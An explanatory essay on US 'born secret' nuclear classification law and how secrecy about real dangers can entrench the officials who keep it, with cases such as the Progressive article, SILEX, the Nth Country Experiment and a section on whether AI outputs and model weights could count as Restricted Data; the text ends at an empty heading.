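# Born-Secret Classification: How Secrecy About Real Dangers Can Entrench the Experts Who Keep It

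## Nuclear secrecy and the question of who may judge it

Under United States law, information about how to design, make or use a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment someone creates it. No official has to classify it, and the rule applies to a student working in a library as well as to a government physicist. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret." Its legal category is Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information stays in that category until the government declassifies it.

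In early 1979 officials applied the rule to a writer who had never worked in the weapons program. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Wilson (2021) points out in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that Morland had little training in physics and no access to government secrets. According to a Kirkus Reviews notice of his later book, he worked from encyclopedia articles, college textbooks, technical papers, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons plants. On February 27 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy, which was responsible for making nuclear weapons, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two officials read the article and concluded that a significant portion was Restricted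 Data. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors, told them so and asked them not to publish. The next day an official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued. The trial judge, Warren (1979), set out this sequence in his findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

Morland's side said that everything in the article was already public. Warren accepted that scattered sources contained some of it, but found that the public literature suggested several possible designs and nowhere correctly described the American one. That finding is hard for an outsider to check. Anyone with a good library can compare the article with what others have published, but only someone who already knows the secret can tell which published design is correct, and the people who knew it worked for the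 government or had its permission.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

An official classifies information by determining that its release would damage national security and marking it as secret. For most subjects, the rules come from presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt signed the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and Barack Obama signed the one now in force, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The current order has three levels: Confidential for information whose release could cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must belong to the government, come from its work or be under its control. The official must set a date for release, usually within ten years and at most twenty-five,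 with longer periods for a few subjects such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Restricted Data falls outside these limits because Obama's order leaves it to the Atomic Energy Act. While the Progressive case was pending, Goodale (1979) observed in *'Born Classified'* that the government had to show only that the article fitted the statutory definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the statute requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified, leaked or taken the information.

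A clearance is official permission to see classified information. The Department of Energy (2022) tells applicants that a clearance means the government has judged a person trustworthy enough to receive and protect secrets. The department's own version, an "access authorization," also covers Restricted Data, which the department lists as a major difference from other agencies' clearances. To read a particular document, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their official work requires that specific information. Obama's order defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch. Day to day, whoever holds the document makes that decision. A government briefing for cleared staff, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, makes the holder responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need to know.

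Nobody has an enforceable right to a security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine refit facility in Washington State when the Navy denied him one, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy in 1988. Lawyers have often read the ruling as preventing courts from reviewing the merits of a denial, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*.

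People can contest ordinary classification, though mostly from inside the system. Obama's order encourages authorized holders of a secret to challenge its status, and members of the public can ask an agency to review specific information for release. A panel of experts and senior officials hears appeals of both kinds, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification and issued new appeal procedures in August 2026. The panel's members must qualify for access, and the president can change their decisions.

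### From the Manhattan Project to the Department of Energy

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, some of whom saw that a chain reaction was possible and agreed in the late 1930s to withhold results. The army took over when the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, began in 1942. Its director, General Leslie Groves, imposed compartmentalization, the rule that no one should know more than their job required. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, relays Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working toward an atomic weapon. The policy also hindered the technical work. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, won an exception by persuading Groves that the work would stall unless scientists could talk across specialties, and he set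 up regular colloquia at Los Alamos.

The secrecy was partly aimed at the enemy, but Groves also wanted to keep the knowledge from all other nations, apparently including allies. The project's leaders also feared that if too many elected politicians knew about the bomb, they might judge it a waste of money and stop funding it. As the work neared success, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been told. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt died.

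Days after Hiroshima, the government published a history of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, which had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. It covered the project's physics and organization but gave only bare facts about how the weapon fitted together. The report thus set the limits of what scientists could discuss.

Many of the scientists who had run the wartime system expected its severest restrictions to end with the war. Oppenheimer argued for controlling nuclear materials more than knowledge, since uranium ore and enrichment plants are much harder to hide than a document. Congress instead chose to control knowledge, through a new legal category called Restricted Data. Wilson, summarizing Wellerstein, gives considerable weight to the chance timing of a leak by Groves, who released news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946, while a congressional committee was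 drafting the law. Without that leak, on this account, the category might never have existed.

The Act put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of deciding what was Restricted Data and what to release. The Commission also owned the laboratories and factories that produced the weapons. Congress abolished it in the mid-1970s, and a short-lived successor agency took over its weapons and classification work before both passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977. When the department read Morland's manuscript in 1979, it was therefore responsible both for building nuclear weapons and for keeping information about them secret.

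### The entrenchment claim

Hazard-based secrecy is justified on the grounds that the information itself could help someone cause great harm. Nuclear weapon design is the standard example, and AI companies now give a similar reason for withholding some of their research and models. Incumbents are the people and institutions that hold such a secret and decide who else may see it. Everyone without access is an outsider, including judges, most legislators, and scientists who are fully competent in the field.

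The entrenchment claim is that a real danger can justify rules under which only the people already in control can tell whether the rules are still needed. Entrenchment here means control that has become hard to review, correct or end, whether or not anyone intended it.

The claim is consistent with the danger being real and not exaggerated. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physics work at Los Alamos, thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect," a remark that FAS quotes in its review of Wellerstein's book. If Bethe was right, tight control made sense at first, because the key idea was short enough, in Wellerstein's phrase, to give away on the back of a napkin. Whether it still made sense ten or thirty years later depended on whether other countries had found the idea for themselves,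 how close the open literature had come to it, and whether ignorance of the design was what held a country back.

Warren's ruling shows how hard those facts are to interpret from outside. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American one, and inferred that the information was not easy to get. But he also accepted that building one takes a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. Perhaps the industry was the obstacle and secrecy contributed little. Wellerstein leans toward that view of the whole nuclear record. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to know the design and what foreign programs were missing, and governments keep both secret.

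The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy," and the philosopher Sissela Bok argued in 1983 that as secrets multiply, officials classify information to protect themselves as well as the nation. Shapin quotes both. These claims are stronger than the entrenchment claim, which doesn't require elite rule to be inevitable or officials to be self-serving. An honest official who is wrong about the value of a secret is about as hard for outsiders to correct as a dishonest one, because the material that would expose the mistake is also secret.

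Even when outsiders guess a secret correctly, they may not learn that they were right. In the late 1940s, physicists with no connection to the weapons program began to publish pieces with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb." The Atomic Energy Commission would confirm that these pieces contained real secrets if it censored them, and would seem to confirm their contents if it approved them, so it settled on "no comment." This was a sensible policy, but it left the physicists unable to learn from the Commission whether they were right.

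### Technique, evidence and decisions

Officials can cite a single danger to keep three things secret: the technique, the evidence and their own decisions. The technique is the dangerous method itself, such as the hydrogen bomb design principle that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951. The evidence is whatever shows that the technique is dangerous and that secrecy keeps others from getting it. It includes test results, estimates of how much a design would help a particular country, and comparisons with published work. The decisions are how officials respond to the danger, including what they build, whom they tell, what they spend and which risks they impose on other people.

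Much of what the nuclear agencies kept secret was not about how to make weapons. In November 1949 a senator revealed on live television that American scientists were working on a weapon a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, which disclosed a decision but no design. After the Cold War the government disclosed that it had never officially announced about 20 percent of its nuclear tests, and that in the 1940s researchers had carried out radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. These later disclosures would be of little use to a bomb designer, but they matter to anyone judging how the program treated the public.

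The argument from hazard applies most directly to technique. Warren relied on this when he ruled against the magazine, saying he could see no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb's construction to debate nuclear policy. In a brief to his court, the Federation of American Scientists took a similar view and suggested that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion. If technique separates cleanly from evidence and decisions, incumbents can keep the technique secret while outsiders still judge the policy.

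Decisions are the easiest to separate from technique. Evidence is harder, because it often reveals part of the technique. Under the court's order, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, could not even confirm or deny other published material that offered a clue to the article's contents. He told MPR (1979) that this made it difficult to explain the case in public. When the magazine later asked Warren to lift the order, his written answer was itself classified, according to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case. Ordinary classification has a similar problem. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually, so a list of library articles could in principle be secret even though every article on it is public.

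People who press for disclosure often want something other than technical information. When Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, set out to release nuclear information, environmentalists wanted environmental records, arms controllers wanted the size of the stockpile and historians wanted something else, according to FAS, though laser fusion scientists did want technology. There was also a good deal of classified technical data that nobody had asked for or that everyone agreed should stay secret.

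### Exclusion and entrenchment

Exclusion is common and often harmless. A patient under anaesthetic is unconscious, untrained and has no say in how the surgeon operates. But the patient can tell afterwards whether the pain has gone, show the scans to a second surgeon, look up how other patients fared, and go elsewhere next time, so the surgeon remains answerable for the operation. Entrenchment would begin if the hospital kept the results secret, let only doctors it chose read the chart, and could stop any other hospital from performing surgery.

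Nuclear secrecy is closer to the second hospital than to the first, though not in every respect. When a country fails to build a bomb, it is hard to tell whether secrecy or a shortage of factories stopped it. Only someone with a clearance and a need to know can give a second opinion on the design, and the executive branch decides who has either. One side of any dispute about secrecy therefore has a large say in who is qualified to join it, though this does not make cleared scientists dishonest or uniform in their views.

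The comparison with the second hospital is weakest on replacement, because voters choose the president, who chooses the energy secretary. As secretary, O'Leary published a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields, the inventories of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the classified research on one approach to fusion. FAS's reviewer, who was on the periphery of her effort and plainly admired it, concludes that reform depends more on who runs the agency than on the wording of the classification rules. He or she also concedes that O'Leary's successors were more like her predecessors than like her.

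## How the born-secret rule works

The born-secret rule follows from how Congress defined Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act. The definition covers all information about certain subjects except what the government has chosen to release. A new result on one of those subjects is therefore Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even though no sentence in the Act declares nuclear information secret from birth.

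### What counts as Restricted Data

The 1946 Act covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. It exempted only data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security." Arvin Quist explains in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, a chapter of a history of government classification, that this test was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might give an adversary some help.

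Congress had considered an early, narrower draft of the bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. A witness warned the Senate committee that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion," and the final Act restricted both. The preceding chapter of the same history, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes this change and compares the 1946 definition with the one that replaced it.

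That successor dates from 1954, when Congress rewrote the Act to let private companies build power reactors. Still in force as section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, though Congress chose the term partly with fusion fuel in mind. The word "design" was also new in 1954. The Code defines it to include drawings, specifications and the research data behind them. As written, section 2014(y) applies regardless of who produced the information, whether it is correct or whether its release would do any harm.

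Officials consider harm only when deciding whether to release something. Since 1954 they have had to declassify whatever they determine they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security," a looser test than the one it replaced. The U.S. Code, under *Policy of Commission*, also requires them to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The text still refers to the Commission, but the power now belongs to the Department of Energy. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree to the release, and if the two departments cannot agree, the president decides.

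### Crimes and court orders

An outsider can work out Restricted Data without committing a crime, because acquiring it is illegal only for someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses it to anyone with either intent can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it without such intent, but with "reason to believe" that others will use it in either way, faces up to ten years. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the information lawfully.

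People inside the system face a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees commit an offense by knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, whatever they expect that person to do with it. A physicist with no government ties is therefore somewhat freer than the phrase "born secret" suggests. However, Congress removed one procedural safeguard in 1990, when it stopped requiring prosecutors to have the Attorney General's express direction to bring a case for communicating Restricted Data.

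The government can also act before a disclosure. If the department judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order to stop them. The court may grant the order once the department shows that the violation is coming, according to the U.S. Code's section on injunctions. A court order that stops a publication before it appears is called a prior restraint, and the government sought one against *The Progressive*.

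### Silence means secret

The Atomic Energy Act keeps the information it covers secret unless the government declassifies it, no matter who the information belongs to. Obama's executive order normally covers only the government's own information, which stays open unless an official classifies it.

Officials exercise judgment both when they classify an ordinary secret and when they declassify it, but Quist points out that with Restricted Data they in theory exercise it only when they declassify. As a result, the government never has to explain why a new piece of nuclear information should be secret, and anyone who wants it released has to persuade the government to act. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, said that the words "born classified" "give the professional classificationist unanswerable authority."

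Scientists had met a similar default before the Act took effect. In 1946 the Manhattan Project began releasing wartime papers, using a guide that listed what reviewers could declassify. At first the Army allowed an item to be published only if the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several project scientists objected that the guide was supposed to give broad guidance and leave the details to expert reviewers, and the Army soon gave way, as Quist recounts. The scientists could win that argument because they had clearances and had read the guide.

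The department has since softened the default through regulation. Its current rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presume that new information within the statutory definition is Restricted Data only until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination." The director must consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would significantly help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public discussion. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. The rules presume that basic science is unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are secret. They also forbid officials to use the category to hide lawbreaking or prevent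 embarrassment.

These limits are real, but their legal basis is uncertain. When the department first issued such rules in 1998, Quist doubted that the Act allowed them. If the statute itself makes the information secret, an official cannot decline to classify it and can release it only under the "undue risk" test. The more generous standard therefore depends on a regulation that the department wrote, and a department official decides when a doubt is significant.

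### A physicist working at home

Suppose a physicist with no security clearance or government contract reads published research and derives a new result relevant to nuclear weapons design. She writes it in a notebook that nobody else has seen.

Under the Act, the result is already Restricted Data. The regulations presume that new information within the definition is secret, but they also say that the department may classify privately generated information only through a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who cannot delegate the task. They do not settle whether the notebook is secret now or only after that decision. With a possible ten-year sentence for guessing wrong, a careful physicist would assume that it is secret now.

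She has broken no law by having the idea or writing it down. Explaining it to a colleague is a crime only if she intends harm or has reason to believe someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Posting it online is much riskier, because foreign weapons programs can read it there and a prosecutor would argue that she knew this.

She could ask the Office of Classification, but that would show her result to the people who can restrict it. She could instead publish and wait for experts to react, but the scientists best able to judge her result cannot comment on it. The "no comment" policy of the 1940s is now a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, and it binds everyone with access to Restricted Data.

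If the Secretary classifies her result, the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, but the notice need not reveal any details. The rules give her no right to see the reasons, which may contain Restricted Data. She could read them only with a clearance and a need to know. Quist notes that she could even lose permission to possess her own work.

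She has few ways to contest the decision. Only people who already have access can use the formal procedure for challenging a classification. As a member of the public, she may propose that the department declassify the information, and a senior department official will consider her proposal. The interagency panel that hears appeals over ordinary classification cannot review the decision, because it has authority only over information classified under an executive order. Unless the dispute reaches a court, it stays within the executive branch, and a dispute over weapon design can stay within the department that builds the weapons.

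The result could be released if the director found that it lay outside the definition, or that the need for secrecy was in significant doubt. The department might also declassify it later, since it must review its classification guides at least every five years, but Restricted Data has no automatic release date. If another scientist published the same result, that would help her argue that it was widely known, but it would not release the information by itself. Quist records that as early as March 1947 the Commission told its staff not to treat publication abroad as authority to declassify certain topics. Today, an unauthorized disclosure still does not automatically end the secrecy, though a sufficiently authoritative or credible one will prompt officials to consider declassification.

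### Secrets from private laboratories

The clearest case is SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. Quist calls this the first such decision under the 1998 regulation.

The government had restricted private inventions before SILEX. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists, at first described SILEX as unique. He published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the department's Office of Classification, told him of at least one other case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology," another way of separating isotopes with lasers. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated some of the laser fusion technology developed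 by KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified.

Formal decisions are probably a poor measure of how far the rule reaches, because people have often complied with informal government requests. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies with government permits were privately researching how to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The Commission asked them to stop, and they did. Weston-Dawkes spoke of "a long history" of officials approaching private researchers about work that needed a classification review. No public count records how much research people dropped after such a conversation, or never began.

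Secrecy News observes that disputes like the one over Morland's article concerned information that the government had already generated and classified. Officials could compare his text with what they knew. With SILEX, the government restricted a new technique that it had not produced. The inventor of such a technique may understand it better than the officials who restrict it, but still has no right to see how they assessed the danger.

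The department has used a more gradual rule for isotope separation. Private researchers could work openly on most new methods until the work showed "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist jokes that this information becomes classified only at "adolescence." A 1972 notice told isotope separation researchers to contact the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could tell them what to restrict and report. Researchers have to judge when they have reached that point, but they can at least recognize it without a clearance.

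### Fair warning and early danger

Early critics of the Act complained that scientists could not know what it forbade. The statute names its subjects so broadly that much of nuclear physics might seem to be covered. The details are in classification guides that outsiders cannot consult. In 1945 the scientists who drafted the first declassification policy advised against distributing their full list of topics, because it gave an overall picture of the bomb project. The department still limits its guides to people with a need to know, sometimes even when a guide is unclassified. Two commentators whom Quist quotes compared the system to a tribe that locks its war god's image in a temple and forbids even the attendants to see all of it.

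Defenders of the rule reply that a weapons idea may be dangerous before any official has read it. If information stays open until someone classifies it, a scientist can publish a discovery before the government knows about it. Something like this happened in 1940, when American physicists were restricting their own publications by informal agreement. L. A. Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a paper on making the element now called plutonium. Shortly afterwards, Berkeley scientists published a journal report on the discovery of neptunium, which gave a clue that plutonium might work in a weapon. British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy officially protested.

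This is a good argument for some control over unreviewed work, which ordinary classification would not supply because an executive order does not normally cover private research. It is a weaker argument for leaving scientists to guess. A rule that nobody outside can interpret also protects the secret badly, because a scientist who does not realize that a result is sensitive has no reason to hold it back. Clearer warnings are difficult to give, though, because a foreign weapons program could use a precise public list of forbidden results to learn where to look. The isotope notice avoided this by describing a stage of the work and leaving out the technical details that made it dangerous.

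### No ruling from an appellate court

No appellate court has settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The obvious objection is that the First Amendment protects people who publish ideas they worked out for themselves, and that prior restraints are among the hardest limits on speech to justify. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, found only one case in which the government had gone to court to control Restricted Data when a private party refused to comply. The government dropped that case, against *The Progressive*, after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

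The position has changed little since. In Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), Aftergood called the power to classify private work "constitutionally questionable" and said it was last used on SILEX. Lawyers predicting how a court would treat the rule still start from a single trial judge's 1979 order, which does not bind other courts, partly because almost everyone else did what officials asked. When a magazine cuts the offending sentences or a company stops its research, courts have nothing to decide, so the rule has lasted for eighty years with very little outside examination.

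### AI outputs and model weights

A large language model can also produce nuclear information without any government involvement. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act may already cover this. They write that a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. The government took the same view of Morland's article, claiming that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another."

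Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what users see, so perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and filtering becomes extremely difficult. They suggest that if the public could then retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, some or all of the weights might have been secret from the moment that training encoded the information.

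The claim about outputs fits the statute fairly well. Restricted Data is "all data" on the listed subjects, and nothing in the definition requires a human author. Weights are a harder case. The criminal provision lists a "model" among the things that can contain Restricted Data, but the word comes between "plan" and "instrument" in a list from the 1940s and 1950s, and surely refers to a physical model. A prosecutor would do better with the broader phrase at the end of the list, "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data." That might describe weights from which a user can extract a weapon design that the AI model memorized. It fits less well if the AI model has learned ordinary physics and can work out the design when someone asks. A good textbook also helps a capable reader derive such a design, and the regulations presume that basic physics is unclassified. Zhang and Henderson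 recognize that AI systems able to do research on their own raise this question, but leave it open.

Zhang and Henderson's argument is weakest on state of mind. Software cannot have "reason to believe" anything, so the government would have to show that the company or its staff did. They think this would not be difficult. As they read Warren's ruling, he more or less assumed the publisher's state of mind once he had found the information potentially harmful, and AI companies have said publicly that their models might create nuclear risks. But the statute requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the data to cause injury or help a foreign nation. A general warning about future models does not show that a company knew a particular model contained Restricted Data, let alone that it expected anyone to misuse it. Zhang and Henderson also describe receiving Restricted Data as a crime for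 someone who has reason to believe it will cause injury. But the U.S. Code requires actual intent, so a curious user who asks a chatbot about bombs does not commit that offense just by reading the answer.

The department's own rules also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, in writing, whether private information is Restricted Data. They could do that for one set of published weights, but doing it for each of millions of chatbot answers would be impractical.

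Even so, an AI company has good reason to worry, because it is in much the same position as the physicist at her kitchen table. To find out whether its model can produce nuclear secrets, it has to prompt the model for them, and its staff may then read Restricted Data without clearances. They cannot consult the guides, so only the government can tell them what they have found. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and explain how companies should test their models. They say private conversations with officials might work for a few big laboratories, but smaller developers will need an open process. Without one, they would have to guess at limits that the large companies had learned.

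Zhang and Henderson think that the Act could also override state laws on nuclear information from AI, including parts of a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. But they are not sure that the federal rule is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about the information and more about the later steps toward a weapon.

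## What secrecy about a danger can achieve

A secret can be worth keeping even if it eventually gets out. A rival who gets a weapon five years late may get it after the war has ended. If defenders learn of a weakness before attackers, they have time to repair it, which is one reason the National Security Agency has worried about open research on code-breaking. Some people could follow instructions for a dangerous technique but could never work it out themselves. Withholding the instructions may stop them completely, even if it only delays a government.

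The scientists who drafted the first declassification policy in 1945 saw good reasons for close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But they expected the same control to weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty years, because they thought its long-term strength came from open science. Another chapter of Quist's history, *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, quotes their report.

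### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard". He defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from its possible spread, when the information may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard needs no such details, since a capable reader can fill them in. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, and no classification rule could undo that. Pointing out which of many public facts is dangerous creates an attention hazard. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and even a well-meant warning can shorten the search.

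Bostrom also separates hazards by who gains. In an enemy hazard, an existing adversary learns something that makes it more dangerous. In a development hazard, progress in a field creates harmful capabilities whether or not any particular rivalry exists. The value of delay is easier to judge against an enemy, because a country can ask whether it will be ready in time. Delaying a development hazard helps only if people use the time to prepare.

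Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### The irreversibility argument

Suppose a laboratory can't tell whether a new result is dangerous. If it withholds the result for a year and then learns it is harmless, it can still publish, having lost a year's benefit, but it can't recall the copies of a dangerous result it has already published. When the possible harm is large enough, the laboratory should therefore wait even if it thinks the result is probably safe. Judge Warren reasoned similarly in the Progressive case, calling the imbalance a "disparity of risk."

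This is a good argument for a pause, but it doesn't establish when the pause should end. Waiting is useful if someone uses the time to learn more about the danger. If nobody does, the same argument will justify secrecy again each year, and a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Publication can also come too late to matter. In October 1949 scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. The government declassified their report only in 1974, as DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) point out in *Born Secret*. By then the United States had been building hydrogen bombs for two decades, and readers could no longer influence the choice. Officials had justified keeping the debate secret by assuming that Soviet scientists would not think of such a weapon unless Americans discussed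 it in public, but the Soviet scientists thought of it anyway. The irreversibility argument applies much better to instructions for building a weapon than to advice on whether to build one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to measure how much protection design secrecy gave against an "Nth country," analysts' term at the time for whichever nation might get the bomb next. Nonexperts had tried something similar before. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a group of Pennsylvania physicists held seminars on the bomb after Hiroshima, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report, to show that they needed no special expertise.

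Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden, whose doctorate was on liquid helium, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The design had to be "credible" and have a "militarily significant" yield. The laboratory explained this only by saying that a few such weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

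The team could read anything unclassified and ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments. The staff answered only what the team asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares this to a New Englander who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the driver is headed the wrong way. The overseeing committee communicated with the team only in writing, so nobody could give away an answer by raising an eyebrow. The physicists also needed clearances, because whatever they worked out would be born secret.

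The laboratory had expected the project to last a year. The team finished its report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it on writing and documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the team the results of an imaginary test, and the committee threw a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club."

Nobody built the device, so weapons specialists judged it on paper, using secret computer codes the team had never seen. In the few released sentences of their critique, the specialists disagreed with some of the team's numbers and called the team's confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. From these fragments, Wellerstein (2012) concluded in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that there was no evidence the design was a success, though it might have been.

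The evidence has improved since then. The National Security Archive (2025) published the 1969 report, in which James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the team's briefings, says the experiment succeeded and that its success was not itself secret. A State Department notice from the period also calls the design "workable." Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the team to expect an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima." The laboratory evidently considered the design a success, but outsiders still can't check its judgment because the Department of Energy has blacked out the main conclusions, most of the design and even the list of public sources the team used.

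Frank suggested to an audience that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew, as the Manhattan Project's scientists had not, that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research in related fields. Even so, they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. So by the mid-1960s, secrecy probably did little to keep an atomic bomb design from a government with good physicists, but it may still have protected something about the hydrogen bomb.

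### John Aristotle Phillips's paper

In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate made a much rougher attempt. John Aristotle Phillips, who described himself as a below-average physics student, wanted to support the weapons designer Ted Taylor, who argued that terrorists lacked only the nuclear material for a crude bomb and that governments should guard it better. Phillips used declassified reports, basic physics and telephone calls to companies, some of them under false pretenses. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, refused to give him any classified information.

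The government never seized Phillips's paper, though parts of it could have been born secret. Time magazine later wrote that it "had to be classified by the Federal Government." That story of official suppression may have begun because Dyson, who gave the paper an A, took it out of circulation himself. In early 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. The French asked for a copy too, and Phillips politely refused both, according to Lange in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine. Time's report that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips seems exaggerated.

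Phillips's paper is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment. Dyson thought the sketch was too rough to judge whether the bomb would explode, but he was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had gathered the information. Phillips had done some of the searching an attacker would need to do, so publicizing his work carried an attention hazard. But Taylor's warning could lead to better guards around plutonium only if people heard it.

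### Independent discovery

Basic discoveries are especially hard to keep from rivals. In December 1938, German chemists found that uranium atoms can split. Over a few weeks in March and April 1939, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union independently estimated how many neutrons each split releases. Each result implied that a chain reaction was possible. By the end of 1940, six countries, including Germany and Japan, had groups studying uranium, mostly with weapons in mind. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* estimates that if Germany had kept the 1938 discovery secret, scientists elsewhere would probably have made it within months.

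The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. None of the four later countries provides a clean test of how much American secrecy delayed them. The dates probably depended more on outside help, factories and political will than on how long each country would have needed to work out a design alone. Soviet spies had obtained American design information, British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and China had Soviet help in its early years. France did not commit itself to a weapon until the 1950s.

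The hydrogen bomb is a better example for defenders of secrecy. France took more than eight years to get from its first atomic test to its first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1968. China, a much poorer country, took less than three. France may have taken longer partly because its scientists lacked an idea the design needed, but its priorities and its supply of enriched uranium may also have delayed it.

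The most convincing success of nuclear secrecy involved a single measurement. In 1940 American physicists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and, fearing a German bomb, did not publish the result. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and did not seriously consider carbon for their reactors. The United States used carbon in its first reactors, including those that made plutonium for weapons. Quist judges in his history that the correct figure would probably have made the German work much more successful. The secret lasted through the war, but keeping it would have gained the Americans nothing if the Germans had measured carbon correctly themselves.

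Bostrom suggests that a country may also be unable to hide weapons more than about one generation ahead of its rival's. If so, inventing faster would push both countries toward more destructive weapons without lengthening the leader's lead.

### Materials, industry and skill

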